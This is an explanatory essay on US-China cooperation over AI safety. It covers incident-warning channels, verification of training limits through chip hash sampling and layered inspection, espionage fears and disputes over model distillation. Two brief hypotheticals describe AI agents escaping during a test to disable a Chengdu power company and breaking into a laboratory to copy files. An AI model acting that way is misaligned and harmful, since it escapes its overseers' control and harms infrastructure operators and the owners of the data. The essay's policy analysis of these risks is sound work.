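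A warning is meant to stop the other side from mistaking an accident for an attack, a danger that Christopher LaRoche raised in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It works only if the other side believes it. Suppose an agent from Larkspur, the invented American AI company, escapes during a test and disables a power company in Chengdu. Washington tells Beijing that it was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so Beijing would want evidence, such as the agent's logs. Larkspur would object to handing them over because they would also show how its newest model plans and carries out an attack.

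An incident channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often cut off contact when relations are bad, which is when an incident channel would be most useful. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff. Engineers who exchange routine test messages every week might be more likely to keep answering during a crisis than a minister, whose decision to take a call is a political signal.

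### Is China the reason for policy at home?

The rivalry also affects what each country does about safety at home. Politicians and companies often say that China leaves them no choice. One way to test this claim is to ask what they would probably do if China had no AI industry.

In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He would probably be reluctant even without the rivalry. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI for hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office, a week before DeepSeek's R1 unsettled the American stock market. In Shenzhen he objected to rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", an argument that does not depend on China. Competition with China has made his position easier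 to defend to people who worry about safety, but he held it before Chinese models came close to American ones.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing AI development while keeping the controls on chips in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Only the third proposal requires China's participation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators on its own, and coordination within the industry depends mainly on its American competitors. Competition with China therefore does not explain why American companies had not taken the first two steps earlier. It better explains the chip controls, which are meant to preserve the lead that a slowdown would use up, though they also benefit Anthropic as a competitor of Chinese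 developers.

Beijing has rejected a slowdown, partly because of American policy. A Chinese official could reasonably see a proposal that leaves the chip controls in place as a way to make China's second place permanent. The AI Plus plan is probably another reason. It commits Chinese officials to spreading AI through the economy by 2030, and they would want to meet those targets even if Washington lifted every restriction. Beijing does support some restraint, and has proposed controlling exports of AI tools that can hack.

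The suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic models in June 2026 is harder to explain by concern about China alone. Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and a restriction on foreign nationals also affects British and Japanese researchers. The suspension would do little to stop distillers who buy access from resellers under false names. It might hinder a spy with a legitimate account, so the fear of Chinese espionage may have been sincere. But a general wish to reserve the most capable models for Americans would better explain why the restriction was not limited to Chinese nationals. Such restrictions can also harm safety work, because many of the people who test American models for dangerous behaviour are foreign.

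### What rivals can tell each other

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, examines which kinds of joint safety research would be least risky. They considered whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one partner a chance to harm the other, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software. They concluded that research on verification and shared protocols (agreed procedures) may be suitable.

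Some safety research can be risky to share with a rival because it also makes AI systems more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, began partly as a way to make AI systems follow human intentions. It also helped turn a text predictor that was awkward to use into ChatGPT. A government that gave its rival a better method of this kind might make the rival's models both safer and more competitive.

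Other information is easier to separate from capability, especially if the governments share a reduced version.

| Information | What it could give away | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | That an unreleased model exists, and what it can do | The time, the systems affected, whether the developer has stopped it, and traces that help defenders |
| Definitions of risks | Very little | No reduction needed |
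| Test methods | Questions to train on, or instructions for dangerous tasks | Procedures and scoring rules without the questions |
| Test results | How far ahead or behind a developer is | Whether a model passed an agreed threshold |
| Ways to protect model weights | Gaps in the sharer's own defences | General standards |

Definitions are a sensible place to start, and Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) has taken up the idea of shared terms for AI risks. The two governments cannot agree whether to call the technology AI or SI, and they would benefit from settling what they mean by a "loss of control". Liu's employer also shows how hard it is to separate safety from espionage. Western specialists generally regard CICIR as affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, the service whose officer recruited American turbine engineers. Its researchers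 are useful contacts because their views may reach influential people, but American companies will be careful about what they tell them.

Sharing test methods can be risky. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains questions whose answers are dangerous. A developer can train its model to hack better by having it practice on a good hacking test and using the score as feedback. The two governments could still compare how they run such tests, how much time and computing power they allow, and how they decide that a result is worrying.

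Beijing would learn more than Washington from an exchange of test results on released models, because American and British officials can already test Chinese open-weight models on their own computers, while Chinese testers cannot do the same with Claude or GPT models. To get something comparable in return, American negotiators would have to ask about Chinese models that are closed or not yet released, and an intelligence agency would want the same information.

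Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, although he warns that distrust could hinder even these. More modestly, Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them in its own system.

Scientists and former officials have discussed AI safety for years in track II dialogues, which are unofficial and commit no government to anything. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in one such dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, discusses shared concerns about AI-assisted cyber and biological attacks. In a separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, leading Western and Chinese computer scientists have signed joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed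 red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called on states to set up authorities that could detect AI incidents, respond to them and coordinate with each other.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to two years later resembles the Venice proposal, but the scientists may not have persuaded them, since the OpenAI incidents of summer 2026 would have been reason enough. The unofficial talks are more clearly useful as preparation, because officials who want to negotiate can start from definitions and proposals that experts from both countries have already debated. Suspicion of spying threatens these talks too, because a Chinese researcher whose government advises against travel to the United States, or an American whose employer treats every Chinese contact as a security risk, is less likely to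 attend.

### Why inspectors look like spies

Warnings and definitions do not need much checking. A limit on training does, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a large advantage. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how a data centre uses its chips:

1. Each chip occasionally records a hash of the weights it is working on. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It changes if the file changes, but nobody can practically reconstruct the file from it.
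2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors read the logs of a random sample of chips and check that each hash matches a run the developer has declared.
4. They repeat short parts of the training to check that the declared run really produces those weights.

Random sampling lets inspectors detect a forbidden run by examining fairly few chips. Suppose Larkspur has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for such a run. If every chip in the run has logged a suspicious hash, inspectors who examine *k* chips have a chance of about 1 − 0.99^*k* of finding at least one. For 300 chips, that is 95%. Adding chips that aren't part of the run would help Larkspur avoid detection only if it made the forbidden share much smaller.

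Sampling cannot detect a forbidden run on chips that inspectors do not know about, so smuggled chips are a problem for arms control as well as for export controls. If Alan Hao Hsu and others moved thousands of chips with false papers, neither government can be sure where all of them are. Tracking chips from the factory would help enforce both American trade law and a future agreement. But to get verification, China would have to accept a system that also made it easier to keep chips away from Chinese companies.

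Hashes do not remove the need for trust either. In the fourth step, someone has to repeat parts of the training, which requires the weights, the data and the code. Shavit proposes doing this on a computer that both sides trust and that cannot send the model anywhere. Building one is difficult when each country suspects the other of hiding back doors in hardware. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors, but the episode suggests how Beijing would respond to an American-designed monitoring device.

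*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, offers a partial solution with six largely independent layers of verification, so that states would not have to rely on any one of them. Three use hardware, either security features built into the AI chips or separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If six independent layers each had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. This calculation leaves out weaknesses the layers might share, and much of the technology does not exist yet or still needs testing against determined cheats.

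A whistleblower programme could also protect some conduct that governments now prosecute. Suppose a Larkspur engineer tells a Chinese inspector about a secret training run and shows the inspector an internal document as proof. Under an agreement between the two governments, the engineer could be a protected whistleblower, but without one she could face charges under the Economic Espionage Act. The governments would have to decide in advance what she may reveal and to whom.

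The fear that inspectors will spy is reasonable. American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, as The Washington Post reported in 1999. Even honest talks can yield intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials defended the AI talks because they could give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade sceptical Americans, but it also gives Chinese negotiators a reason to say less.

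The Cold War offers a more encouraging precedent. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived outside one in Utah. They checked what left the factories and did not need to see how workers built it. An AI equivalent would be to count the chips entering a data centre and measure its electricity use from outside. Such limited access could reveal an undeclared expansion without exposing a training recipe, but it would also limit what inspectors could verify, because they could not distinguish training a new model from serving customers with an old one.

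### Can the talks survive the theft disputes?

In 2026 the talks have continued through a series of disputes over stolen or restricted technology.

| Dispute | What happened next |
|---|---|
| 23 April: the White House accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation | In May, Trump and Xi agree to launch an AI dialogue |
| 8 September: American agencies accuse six Chinese developers | That month, officials hold the first dialogue and the presidents agree on an incident channel |
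| 19 October: Washington sanctions five Chinese firms over Google's secrets | On 10 November, Bessent says he expects an exchange on testing |
| 16 November: Washington restricts the renting of chips | Trump and Xi meet three days later; by 4 December there is no announcement that the AI round planned for 27 November took place |

Bessent said even the spying allegations involving Nvidia's chief executive did not come up when Trump met Xi. This record supports the view that the two countries can compete and cooperate at once, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they set up a hotline while spying heavily on each other.

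So far, the talks seem to have affected the disputes more than the reverse. American officials held off on blacklisting DeepSeek before Xi's visit. Asked on 16 November about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, Trump replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." Advocates of tougher enforcement could fairly object that the United States is delaying penalties for real misconduct in exchange for meetings that have produced very little.

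Continued meetings are also a low standard for cooperation, because the two governments could meet for years without telling each other anything important. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

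Theft disputes could also keep both governments from reporting incidents through the channel, because a report could be used as evidence against their own companies. Suppose that a Chinese company's agent breaks into an American laboratory by accident and copies some files. Reporting it would give Washington the company's name and evidence for sanctions or an indictment, whereas American investigators might never identify the source if Beijing said nothing. A sensible Chinese official would therefore keep quiet, and an American official would face a similar choice about an accident in China.

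American aviation has dealt with a similar problem. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless a crime or an accident was involved. The United States and China could promise not to use a prompt warning as evidence against the company that gave it, while keeping the right to punish deliberate theft. The US government would find this hard to accept as long as it suspects that a reported accident might be a cover for theft, so the promise would probably have to depend on the company returning or deleting whatever its agent took.

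The two countries have also negotiated over theft. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply, although the fall had begun about a year before the agreement. In late 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The agreement may have helped for a while, but it broke down as wider relations worsened.

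The agreement covers what governments do or knowingly support, so today it would not clearly cover a private developer that distils Claude through false accounts while officials ignore it. A new agreement would have to specify what each government must do about its own companies once the other presents evidence. That commitment would be more useful than another denial from Beijing, and easier for Washington to check than a promise about secret orders.

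The two governments can probably keep exchanging warnings despite accusations of theft, because each benefits from knowing that an incident is not an attack. Limits on development are much less likely, since verifying them would require each government to let people it suspects of spying near the technology it most wants to protect.
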